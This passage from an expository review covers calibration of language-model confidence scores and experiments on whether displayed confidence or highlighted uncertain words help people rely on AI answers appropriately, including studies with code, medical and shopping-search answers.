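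The prompt also asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged it to reply. Telling the model to use its confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. But Moon found that, with a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention in small open models from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

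Kumaran and colleagues found more responsive behaviour. They gave four models multiple-choice questions with a numbered option to abstain, and stated the confidence threshold directly instead of a penalty. The models abstained more often when the threshold was higher and when they had been less confident about the question beforehand. The researchers also changed the activations associated with confidence in Gemma 3 27B. The abstention rate was 66.5% when they pushed confidence down and 7.0% when they pushed it up, which is strong evidence that an internal confidence signal affects the decision to abstain.

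Even so, the models did not apply the threshold accurately. When GPT-4o's calibrated confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma barely responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. A developer who needs a firm cut-off can have software compare a recalibrated score with the threshold, although the result is only as accurate as the recalibration.

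### Calibration for code

"Correct" code can mean code that passes its tests, matches a reference solution exactly, or needs no edits. Suppose 100 code suggestions each have a confidence score of 70%. If 70 pass their tests but programmers leave only 40 unedited, the score is calibrated for passing tests but 30 percentage points too high for needing no edits.

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) found that raw scores were well calibrated only for exact matches in code completion, and poorly calibrated for passing tests. These are its calibration errors for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with passing all tests as the standard:

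| Task | Product of token probabilities | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a line | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Writing a short function (MBPP) | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Repairing a bug (Defects4J) | 0.28 | 0.73 |

Many different functions can pass the same tests, so the product of the token probabilities is far too low as an estimate of whether a generated function will pass. The average token probability is high for most fluent code, including repairs that fail. Neither score is reliable across all three tasks.

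The paper also reports a skill score, which compares the Brier score B with B₀, the score from always stating the overall success rate:

skill score = 1 − B / B₀

For the 200 answers in the first example, B₀ is 0.24, so the skill score is 1 − 0.255 / 0.24 = −0.06. GPT-3.5's skill scores were negative on every task in the comparison, with both ways of combining probabilities. Showing the average success rate beside every suggestion would have given a better Brier score.

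### Calibration for long answers

A percentage beside a long answer can refer to its individual claims or to the answer as a whole. Either can be calibrated, but checking claim-level scores requires a correctness label for every claim.

Sánchez describes a case in which claim-level scores might have helped. While helping with the paper, Fable 5 produced accurate results tables and three unfounded statements about how the study worked, all in the same confident tone.

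Measured accuracy also depends on how claims are averaged. Suppose nine short answers contain two claims each, all true, and one long answer contains 82 claims, half of them true. Counting every claim equally gives an accuracy of 59%, while averaging the accuracy of the ten answers gives 95%. Errors also tend to occur together within an answer, so a hundred claims from ten answers provide less evidence about calibration than a hundred from separate answers.

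Some training methods now work at the level of individual sentences. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* describes one that attaches a confidence score to each sentence and bases the reward on whether the sentence is judged factually correct. The model then learns to match those judgements, including any mistakes in them.

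## How a displayed score could improve a decision

Even a well-calibrated score may not help the person who reads it. Researchers usually test whether a display helps by running a judge-advisor experiment, in which a person (the judge) sees an AI's answer (the advice) and makes the final choice. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), the design comes from research on how people take advice from one another. Some participants see only the AI's answer, while others also see a confidence score, highlighted words or an explanation.

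In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants answer alone, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. The initial answer helps to separate people who followed the AI from people who already agreed with it. But it also makes participants think about the question before they see any advice, which a chatbot's users rarely have to do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which asked for an initial answer.

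### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Trust is an attitude, which researchers measure by asking people to rate it, while reliance is a behaviour. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person chooses the AI's answer over their own. Trust and reliance can differ, since people may trust a system because it usually agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no choice.

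Neither measure shows whether people decided well. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, therefore report two others. Agreement with correct answers is the share of the AI's right answers that people accept. Error recovery is the share of its wrong answers for which people end with the right one. If each question has one right answer, these determine the final accuracy:

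final accuracy = (AI accuracy × agreement with correct answers) + (AI error rate × error recovery)

For one group in Cohen and colleagues' study, the AI was right on 60% of the questions. Participants accepted 89.2% of its right answers and correctly answered 47.5% of the questions it got wrong, so their accuracy was 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475, or 72.5%.

With two options, anyone who rejects the AI's wrong answer picks the right one, so error recovery is 100% minus the rate of overreliance. This doesn't hold when there are more options, because a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

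In a hypothetical experiment with two-option questions, the AI is right half the time. The display makes people ten percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong.

| | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Agreement with correct answers | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement with wrong answers | 40% | 50% |
| Error recovery | 60% | 50% |
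| Final accuracy | 70% | 70% |

Displaying a score raises people's trust in the model and their agreement with it, but doesn't improve their decisions. Similarly, Villavicencio and colleagues found that shading uncertain words raised agreement without significantly changing accuracy.

A display can change how often people follow the AI or which of its answers they follow. Guo and colleagues separate the two by comparing participants with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI just as often but always on the most suitable questions. They applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants followed the AI slightly too often, but this did little harm. Most of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to be more sceptical would have helped little.

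### What a useful score needs

A score can help people choose which answers to follow only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and if people notice and understand it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to be the proportion of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between interpretations within a single interview. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each interpretation is.

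Finally, when the score is low, the user needs a better option than accepting the answer. Suppose an AI marks half its answers 90% and half 60%, and both labels are calibrated. The user accepts every answer marked 90%. The table compares four ways of handling the answers marked 60%.

| Response to answers marked 60% | Accuracy on those questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accept them | 60% | 75% |
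| Rely on weak knowledge of the subject | 40% | 65% |
| Rely on good knowledge of the subject | 70% | 80% |
| Look up the answer | 95% | 92.5% |

A user with weak knowledge and no way to look things up should accept the AI's answer at either score. The score is accurate, but it can't improve this user's decisions, and it does harm if the user overrides the AI because of it. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) similarly concludes from its experiments that showing confidence helped people adjust their trust, but that better decisions may also require knowledge that makes up for the AI's errors.

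Users may find it hard to combine a calibrated score with their own knowledge, even when that knowledge is useful. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) that perfect calibration does not guarantee that a sensible person can make the best decisions. Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge whether patients will benefit from a treatment. The table shows the share of patients who do benefit in each of four equally sized groups.

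| | Doctor doubtful | Doctor hopeful | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score of 40% | 55% | 25% | 40% |
| AI score of 60% | 40% | 80% | 60% |

The AI's scores are calibrated, and patients do better on average when the doctor is hopeful. Yet when the doctor is doubtful, the best possible rule is to treat patients with a score of 40% and not those with 60%. No sensible doctor would do that, because a higher score should make treatment more attractive. The best rule a sensible doctor would follow is to treat only when the doctor is hopeful and the score is 60%. This gives the right decision for 65% of patients, compared with 67.5% for the best possible rule.

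In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the idea with a card game. Participants saw some of the cards in a pile, guessed the colour of a card drawn from it, and could revise their guess after seeing the AI's confidence. They did better when the AI's confidence was closer to their own, but the researchers had varied how closely the two matched by changing which cards people saw. When they kept the cards the same and adjusted only the AI's scores, participants chose the better colour about two percentage points more often.

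### Doing better than both the person and the AI

People with an AI often do better than people alone, but they may still do worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, they have to correct more of its errors than they reject of its right answers:

AI error rate × error recovery > AI accuracy × (1 − agreement with correct answers)

Suppose people correct half of the AI's errors. If the AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, they fix 10 answers, so they do better than the AI alone if they change fewer than 10 of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI answers 95 correctly, they fix only 2.5 on average and have to introduce fewer errors than that. A more accurate AI therefore leaves people less room to improve on its answers. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly finds that beyond a certain level of ability, it is better to use the AI alone, and that this level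 is lower when the person and the AI have much the same information.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) examines seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's, and then made a final decision. In one, radiologists reading knee scans were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 80% of the time. When the radiologists kept their own diagnosis after the AI disagreed, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times.

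In three of the seven studies, the clinicians and the AI together did better than either did alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues suggest a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

The counts from the four unsuccessful studies point to a different problem: the clinicians resisted most of the bad advice, but they also rejected most of the good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two rates that measure this. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the AI is wrong, and it was 85% to 91% in these studies. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switch when the AI is right, and it was only 16% to 41%.

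Results across many experiments also show that it is hard for a person and an AI together to outperform the better of the two alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations on average. But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. The experiments that tested the AI alone may not be typical of the rest. Still, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) had found a shortfall of 0.23 standard deviations in earlier research, mostly on other kinds of AI. In that analysis, combinations did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

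Some experiments leave almost no room for a joint gain. Guo and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal combination of both sets of answers would have barely beaten the AI alone.

### When people can check the answer

Outside the laboratory, people can often search for an answer or run a test, so the score can help them decide where to spend their time. An interviewee in Warren and colleagues' study said it could show "how much research I should put in myself".

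The AI in the earlier example marks half its answers 90% and half 60%. Out of 100 answers, 25 are wrong, with 5 in the 90% group and 20 in the 60% group. Suppose each check takes two minutes and always finds the right answer.

| Answers checked | Time | Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 minutes | 0 | 75% |
| 50 at random | 100 minutes | 12.5 on average | 87.5% |
| The 50 marked 60% | 100 minutes | 20 | 95% |
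| All 100 | 200 minutes | 25 | 100% |

If accuracy is all that matters, checking everything is best and the score is unnecessary. A fair test therefore has to measure time too, to show whether the display helps people be more accurate in the same time or equally accurate in less. It also needs a group that can search but has no AI, since search alone may be enough.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the stakes. If correcting an error is worth £10 and a check costs £2 of someone's time, checking pays when the chance of error is above 20%, that is, when confidence is below 80%. If the check finds only half the errors, it pays only when confidence is below 60%.

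People seem to weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Overreliance fell when explanations made the AI's answer easier to check, and when a right answer earned more money.

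When people can check answers, agreement no longer shows how much they relied on the AI. People who look up and confirm an answer before accepting it are counted as agreeing, as are those who accept it without reading it. Villavicencio and colleagues therefore recorded searches and clicks on links separately from agreement.

### What common experiments cannot show

Researchers often fix the AI's accuracy so that participants see enough errors. It was right on four of eight questions in Villavicencio and colleagues' study, and on six of ten in two of Cohen and colleagues' studies. But the effect of a display depends on the accuracy they choose. The next table is based on the invented display from earlier, which made people ten percentage points more likely to accept any answer, and on the assumption that people behave the same way whatever the AI's accuracy.

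| AI accuracy | Final accuracy without display | Final accuracy with display |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 72% | 74% |
| 80% | 76% | 82% |

The displayed score never helps anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. It has no effect in the first experiment, but it appears to succeed in the last.

Choosing questions to reach a target accuracy can also make calibrated scores inaccurate. Suppose 1,000 answers carry calibrated scores, half of them 90% and half 60%, so that 750 are right and 250 wrong. A researcher who wants equal numbers of right and wrong answers keeps all the wrong ones and a random 250 of the right ones. The remaining answers marked 90% are right 75% of the time, and those marked 60% are right only 33% of the time. Participants who took the percentages literally would trust the AI too much, even though the scores were accurate for the full set.

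Many experiments also use answers written in advance, as Villavicencio and colleagues did. Everyone then judges the same text, but participants can't rephrase the question or ask the AI to explain a doubtful point. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that the judge-advisor design treats reliance as a choice to accept or reject all or part of the output. This doesn't describe well how someone uses a chatbot's answer as a starting point for their own research.

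People have little chance to learn how reliable a score is in a single session. Villavicencio and colleagues' study took 24 minutes on average. If a participant sees four answers marked 90%, the chance that all four are right is 66% if the label is accurate, and 24% if such answers are really right only 70% of the time. The participant therefore learns little about the label's accuracy from four answers, even after finding out which were right. Regular users might come to understand a score over months, or might stop looking at it. Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance develops over time.

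The participants may also have less reason to be careful than real users. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were laypeople or crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on decisions crowd workers made with AI. Of the 88 that described payment, 41 mentioned a basic payment but no bonus. A worker on a fixed fee earns more per hour by accepting the AI's answer quickly, so these experiments may overstate how readily people would accept advice about their own health or money.

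A higher trust rating is not always an improvement. If an AI is wrong on half the questions, a display that exposes its errors should lower trust. A single rating at the end of a study also can't show whether a participant trusted the correct answers more than the incorrect ones.

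## Experiments that highlight uncertain words or code

Designers highlight uncertain words to show readers which part of an answer to check. Several experiments have tested whether these highlights help people find and correct mistakes.

### Two ways to highlight code

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested highlighting with 30 programmers at a large American technology company. Half had more than five years of Python experience, and 16 had never used an AI code completion tool. The programmers had to correct faulty solutions that OpenAI's Codex model had written for three exercises: checking whether a number's only prime factors are 2, 3 and 5, converting a number to base 7, and finding the most common word in a paragraph. They had up to ten minutes for each exercise.

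Every programmer worked under three conditions, one per exercise, in random order. One solution had no highlights, one had highlights on the tokens with the lowest generation probabilities, and one had highlights on the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit.

The third condition used what Vasconcelos and colleagues call an edit model to predict edits. Nine other programmers had already corrected the same Codex solutions, with six working on each exercise. A token's edit probability was the share of those six who changed or removed it, and the software highlighted any token that at least four of them had edited. The researchers then set the cut-off for generation probability at 0.694 so that each method highlighted about 200 characters across the three exercises.

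| | No highlights | Low generation probability | High edit probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights, out of 7 | | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Programmers who ranked the tool first | 9 | 8 | 13 |

Highlights based on generation probability brought no significant benefit over plain code on any of these measures. Programmers worked significantly faster with the edit model's highlights than with those based on generation probability, and rated the edit model's highlights more useful, although the rating of 3.9 was only about neutral. With the edit model, they also added significantly fewer characters than with plain code. The time it saved compared with plain code was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

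Programmers hit the ten-minute limit on 70% of attempts without highlights or with generation-probability highlights, and on 44% with the edit model. The real differences in speed may be larger than the table shows, and many of the failed tests reflect unfinished work. The programmers' rankings of the tools are also rough, because each programmer saw a different exercise in each condition. One ranked the edit-model tool last because another tool had supplied working code.

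The programmers' edits help explain why the two kinds of highlight performed so differently. The next table gives the share of tokens that programmers changed or removed. The middle column gives the share for the same tokens when nothing was highlighted.

| Tokens | Edited without highlights | Edited with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 21% | |
| Low generation probability | 23% | 26% |
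| High edit probability | 47% | 65% |

On these exercises, tokens with a low generation probability were hardly more likely than average to need a change. They included the starts of loops, comparison signs and the names of new variables, all points where Codex had several acceptable options. Highlighting these tokens barely affected what programmers did. Tokens with a high edit probability were more than twice as likely as average to need a change, and highlighting them made programmers edit them even more often.

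### Whether an edit model could work on new code

The edit model used data from people who had already corrected the same code, which an ordinary tool would not have. In the exercise on common words, it highlighted exactly the two errors that had to be fixed. The experiment therefore shows that highlights help when they are nearly as good as an answer key, but it does not show that software can produce such highlights for code nobody has corrected yet.

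Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a general edit model on records kept by coding tools such as GitHub Copilot, which show how programmers change the tools' suggestions. These records would cover far more code than three exercises, but they mix corrections with changes of style, such as renaming a variable to suit the programmer's preference. They also contain no edits for mistakes that nobody noticed, so a model trained on them would leave those mistakes unmarked, even though programmers need the most help with them.

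Good highlights might also make people less careful elsewhere. In the base 7 exercise, the edit model marked only an unwanted "0" that Codex had added to every result. With the "0" deleted, the program passed all the tests but still failed in one special case they did not cover. Three of the nine programmers with the edit model submitted this incomplete correction, after 6.8 minutes on average. So did three of the ten with generation probabilities, after an average of 9.1 minutes, and two of the eleven without highlights, after 7.5. These numbers are too small to establish that the highlights made programmers submit sooner.

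Codex generated the solutions in June 2022, and its solution to the prime-factor exercise contained words that are not part of Python. Coding agents now run their own programs and would usually catch such an error before a person saw the code. The remaining mistakes are more likely to concern what the program is supposed to do, and may be spread over many files. Results from three short exercises do not show whether highlighting individual tokens would help someone review that kind of work.

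Developers seem to want this kind of help. *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 developers about how they decide whether to trust such tools, and comments from 12 others on possible designs. It describes indicators of a suggestion's quality as promising, but the study collected opinions and did not measure whether anyone found more errors.

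### Medical answers with uncertainty at three levels

Villavicencio and colleagues compared highlighted words with two other ways of showing uncertainty. Their 192 participants, nearly all with a university degree and none with a medical job, answered eight yes-or-no questions about health. GPT-4o mini had written an answer to each question, and four were wrong, including its answer that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved the drug spironolactone for acne. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

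Each person saw one of four versions. One group of 48 saw the answers alone. Another 48 saw a bar with one uncertainty percentage for the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw the words of the answer shaded red, with darker shading for greater uncertainty.

Word-level shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, a statistically significant increase. The other two displays had no significant effect on agreement.

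| Display | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong | Overall agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Shading words made people more willing to accept answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Agreement was 5.9 percentage points higher for right answers and 5.6 points higher for wrong ones. Because half the answers were wrong, the effects on accuracy almost cancelled out, and none of the differences in accuracy was significant.

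Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that when a few words in a paragraph are shaded red, readers may conclude that the others are reliable. Several programmers in the Codex experiment did assume that unmarked code was correct. The medical experiment did not test this explanation directly, which it could have done by varying the number of red words.

The whole-answer display did not help people reject wrong answers either, even when it showed high uncertainty. The AI put two approvals of the drug dupilumab in the wrong order, and the bar beside that answer showed 87% uncertainty. A wrong answer about antihistamines had 75%, but one about a contraceptive had only 42%. Some people may have ignored the bar, and others may have misread high uncertainty as high confidence. One participant wrote, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined".

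### Fewer searches with the step-by-step display

The diagram of reasoning steps led people to check less. Participants who saw it clicked on links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those with no display, and searched the web for 24.7% instead of 34.2%. They also reported relying on the AI's answer more often, but they did not agree with it more. Villavicencio and colleagues think that people used the diagram in place of outside evidence.

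This could be a serious drawback, since every percentage in the diagram came from the same model that had written the answer. However, people who saw the diagram cut back on searches mainly for questions the AI had got right. They searched for 15.7% of those questions and 33.9% of the ones it had got wrong, which was about the same as the overall rate without a display. Without a display, people's searches did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The diagram may therefore have helped people search when the AI was wrong, although their final answers were no better. The link clicks are harder to interpret, because the published rates for right and wrong answers are both well below the published overall rate.

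Participants who searched for answers often still failed to correct the AI's mistakes. One said they had checked carefully and felt very confident, but got only half the questions right. The questions were deliberately hard for people without medical training, so this experiment could not show how much a display helps people who can recognise the right answer when they find it.

The experiment also cannot show whether the level of detail caused the differences between groups. Word shading used generation probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used confidence percentages that the model wrote out. The displays also looked different, and only the diagram included arguments for and against the answer. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this design by arguing that each level needs its own method in practice. The design does allow a fair comparison of three complete displays, but isolating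 the effect of detail would require, for instance, using written confidence percentages at all three levels.

### Highlighted numbers in search answers

Highlighting generation probabilities worked much better in an experiment on shopping. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 120 people used a search tool based on GPT-3 to compare pairs of large cars for a delivery business and choose the one with more cargo space for its length. One group saw plain answers. Another saw measurements highlighted in red if their generation probability was 50% or less and in green if it was higher. A third saw only the red highlights.

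The first two comparisons were easy for the model. In the third, it tended to give a Toyota's cargo space with the rear seats up, which made one of the roomiest cars look like one of the smallest. The task required the figure with the seats down.

| | Plain answers | Red highlights only | Red and green highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice in the hard comparison | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Average number of queries in the hard comparison | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
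| Reliability rating, out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The query counts come from an earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023). Of the people who began the hard comparison by asking the tool for the full answer, 15 of 31 with highlights sent a meaningful follow-up query, compared with 2 of 19 without them. In the preceding easy comparison, when the tool's answer was right, 5 of 24 people with highlights followed up. People therefore checked more when the highlights indicated a problem, instead of checking everything. The reliability ratings did not differ significantly, so a survey alone would not have revealed the improvement.

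Spatharioti and colleagues designed their shopping experiment in a way that suited the highlights. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the hard comparison, so the numbers it got wrong were likely to be red, and a second query would usually produce the right ones. They coloured only measurements, so the highlights avoided the many ordinary words that can have a low probability for reasons of style. In the medical experiment, by contrast, uncertain words were often harmless, and a search often left people no better informed.

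Even with highlights, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car. In an earlier experiment with 90 people, 93% of those using an ordinary search engine got a similar hard comparison right, compared with 47% of those using an AI tool based on GPT-3.5. Each comparison took 3.4 minutes with the search engine and 1.6 minutes with the AI tool. The two experiments used different models, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but an ordinary search engine may have been the better choice for the hard question.

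### Logic questions and a simple reminder

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), highlighting uncertain words made people follow the AI less, whether its advice was right or wrong. About 100 people in each of four groups answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice was right about half the time. One group saw the advice unchanged, and another saw it with uncertain words in pink or red. A third group saw it with a fixed reminder to verify the information, and the fourth saw reasoning that did not state the answer.

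The table covers three of the groups and only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Advice | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| Fixed reminder | 71% | 44% |

Highlighting significantly reduced overreliance. Harmful switching fell by 18 percentage points and useful switching by 14, though the fall in useful switching was not statistically significant. If an AI were right in most disagreements, changes of this size would do more harm than good. The reminder was the only version that significantly improved the balance between useful and harmful switching, although it appeared with both right and wrong advice and contained no information about the advice.

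When the same people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, however, none of the three changes to the advice significantly improved the balance. Bo and colleagues also point out that a reminder may lose its effect once people have seen it hundreds of times.

People who saw advice with highlighted words rated it less accurate and less helpful than people who saw plain advice did, and said it gave them less confidence. On the logic questions, their confidence in their own answers rose more when they were wrong about whether to follow the AI than when they were right.

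It is unclear why highlighting reduced reliance here but raised agreement in the medical experiment. People who have already chosen an answer may treat red words as a reason to keep it, while people without one may look for reasons to accept the answer on the screen. In the logic experiment, every page also had an explanation of the colours, and people could not reduce the number of highlights. Neither experiment varied these features separately.

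### Highlighting by factuality

A factuality score estimates whether a phrase is true, not how predictable its wording was. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2024), participants compared several ways of displaying these scores and most liked the one that coloured every phrase by its score. The colours also exposed several errors in an answer that some participants had thought accurate, and those participants appropriately trusted the model less afterwards.

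The researchers wrote both the answer and its scores by hand, so the results, like those for the edit model, show what might happen if software could identify errors reliably. Warren and colleagues cite another study, by Do and colleagues, in which highlighting by factuality made answers easier to check and raised trust compared with plain text. Neither result shows that people made better decisions.

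*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) had models highlight the facts in a question that their answers relied on, instead of the words the models were unsure about. The highlights helped people with limited time recognise right answers faster and more accurately, but also tended to persuade them that wrong answers were right.

### Density, thresholds and colour

The meaning of a highlight varies between experiments because each designer chooses the threshold for uncertainty. The table shows how four of the experiments would treat a token with a generation probability of 0.55. Bo and colleagues set their cut-offs as log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.61 and 0.37.

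| Experiment | Rule | Token at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Highlight below 0.694 | Highlighted |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Red up to 0.5, green above | Green, if it is a measurement |
| Bo and colleagues | Pink below 0.61, red below 0.37 | Pink |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Darker red as probability falls | Medium red, unless the user hides it |

The same token could look like a warning in one tool and a reassurance in another. A lower cut-off produces fewer highlights but misses more errors. Some programmers wanted a slider so they could choose the balance themselves. Participants in the medical experiment had such a slider, but some called the shading "visual noise", while others found it guided their attention.

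The placement of highlights matters as well as their number. In the Codex experiment, the edit model and the generation probabilities marked about the same number of characters, but most of the edit model's highlights were in the exercise with the most errors, while those based on generation probabilities appeared throughout all three exercises. One programmer remembered a highlight on every second or third line and said, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

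The programmers also commented on sketches of other designs. Most disliked a single score for a whole block of code, because it did not help them find the error. They objected even more strongly to exact percentages for each token, which they had no time to interpret while working. Several liked darker and lighter shading for deciding what to check first. Some suggested scoring a line or a block that does one job, which would give fewer marks than scoring tokens but still narrow the search.

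These preferences differ from those of the people who liked seeing every phrase coloured by factuality. One programmer did not want "a sea of color" and would assume that unmarked code was fine. Colouring everything avoids that assumption by distinguishing text that scored well from text without a score, but it may suit a short answer better than a long program. In the shopping experiment, using green as well as red made little difference to accuracy, and more than two colours worked less well in pilot tests.

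Microsoft's design guidance covers both kinds of token highlighting. *Visual uncertainty highlighting* uses edit probabilities as its example, and *Uncertainty highlighting* uses low generation probabilities. Both pages warn that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advise designers to test such attempts with the system's intended users.

Programmers who noticed a highlight often did not know whether to delete the token, replace it or add something beside it. They wanted to know why the model was uncertain. They were less interested in suggestions for replacing a single token, since they could make such small changes faster themselves. They also disliked highlights that updated while they typed, and some preferred to refresh them with a button.

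Highlighting cannot mark missing text, whatever colour or threshold is used. The special case in the base 7 exercise needed extra code, so there was no token to highlight. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest marking the margin where code may be missing, or showing the possible addition in faint text, but they did not test either idea.

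## Experiments that show one confidence level for the whole answer

A single confidence level can help readers decide whether to rely on an answer, though it can't show them which word to check. In 2020, before chatbots were common, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tested whether it helps people make that decision in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*.

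### Better-placed trust, same decisions

In one experiment, 72 participants predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. A statistical model also made a prediction for each person. Participants practised on 20 cases with feedback. For each of 40 further cases, they made their own prediction and then chose whether to submit it or the model's. They gained 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Half the participants saw the model's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. These confidence levels were well calibrated.

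Participants who saw the scores chose the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who did not see them chose it about equally often at every confidence level. The scores had the same effect on people who had to decide whether to use the model's prediction without seeing it. Showing confidence therefore led people to trust the model more when it was more reliable, but did not significantly improve the accuracy of their final predictions.

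Zhang, Liao and Bellamy think this is because people and the model found the same cases hard. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every confidence level. People rarely disagreed with the model when its confidence was high, so they had little to gain by following it, and their own judgement was no better than the model's when its confidence was low. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati add in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) that people could not tell right from wrong predictions within the same confidence band. To beat the model on cases marked 55%, a person has to know which of those predictions are wrong, and the score doesn't show that.

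The researchers withheld marital status from the model to give some participants an advantage. But the model was still 83% accurate in testing without it, compared with 84% for the full model, so the extra fact was little help. The experiment also had only 36 people in each half, so it could have missed a small improvement in accuracy.

### What people infer from a model's wording

Chatbots usually show no confidence score, so users have to judge an answer's reliability from its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. Across two experiments, 301 people read a model's answers with short explanations and estimated the chance that each was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.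 The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities but did not show it to participants.

The table compares the models' confidence with people's estimates. "Matched wording" means the explanation expressed low, medium or high confidence depending on the model's own score.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE of the model's confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
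| ECE of people's estimates, usual wording | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| ECE of people's estimates, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUROC of the model's confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC of people's estimates, usual wording | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUROC of people's estimates, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

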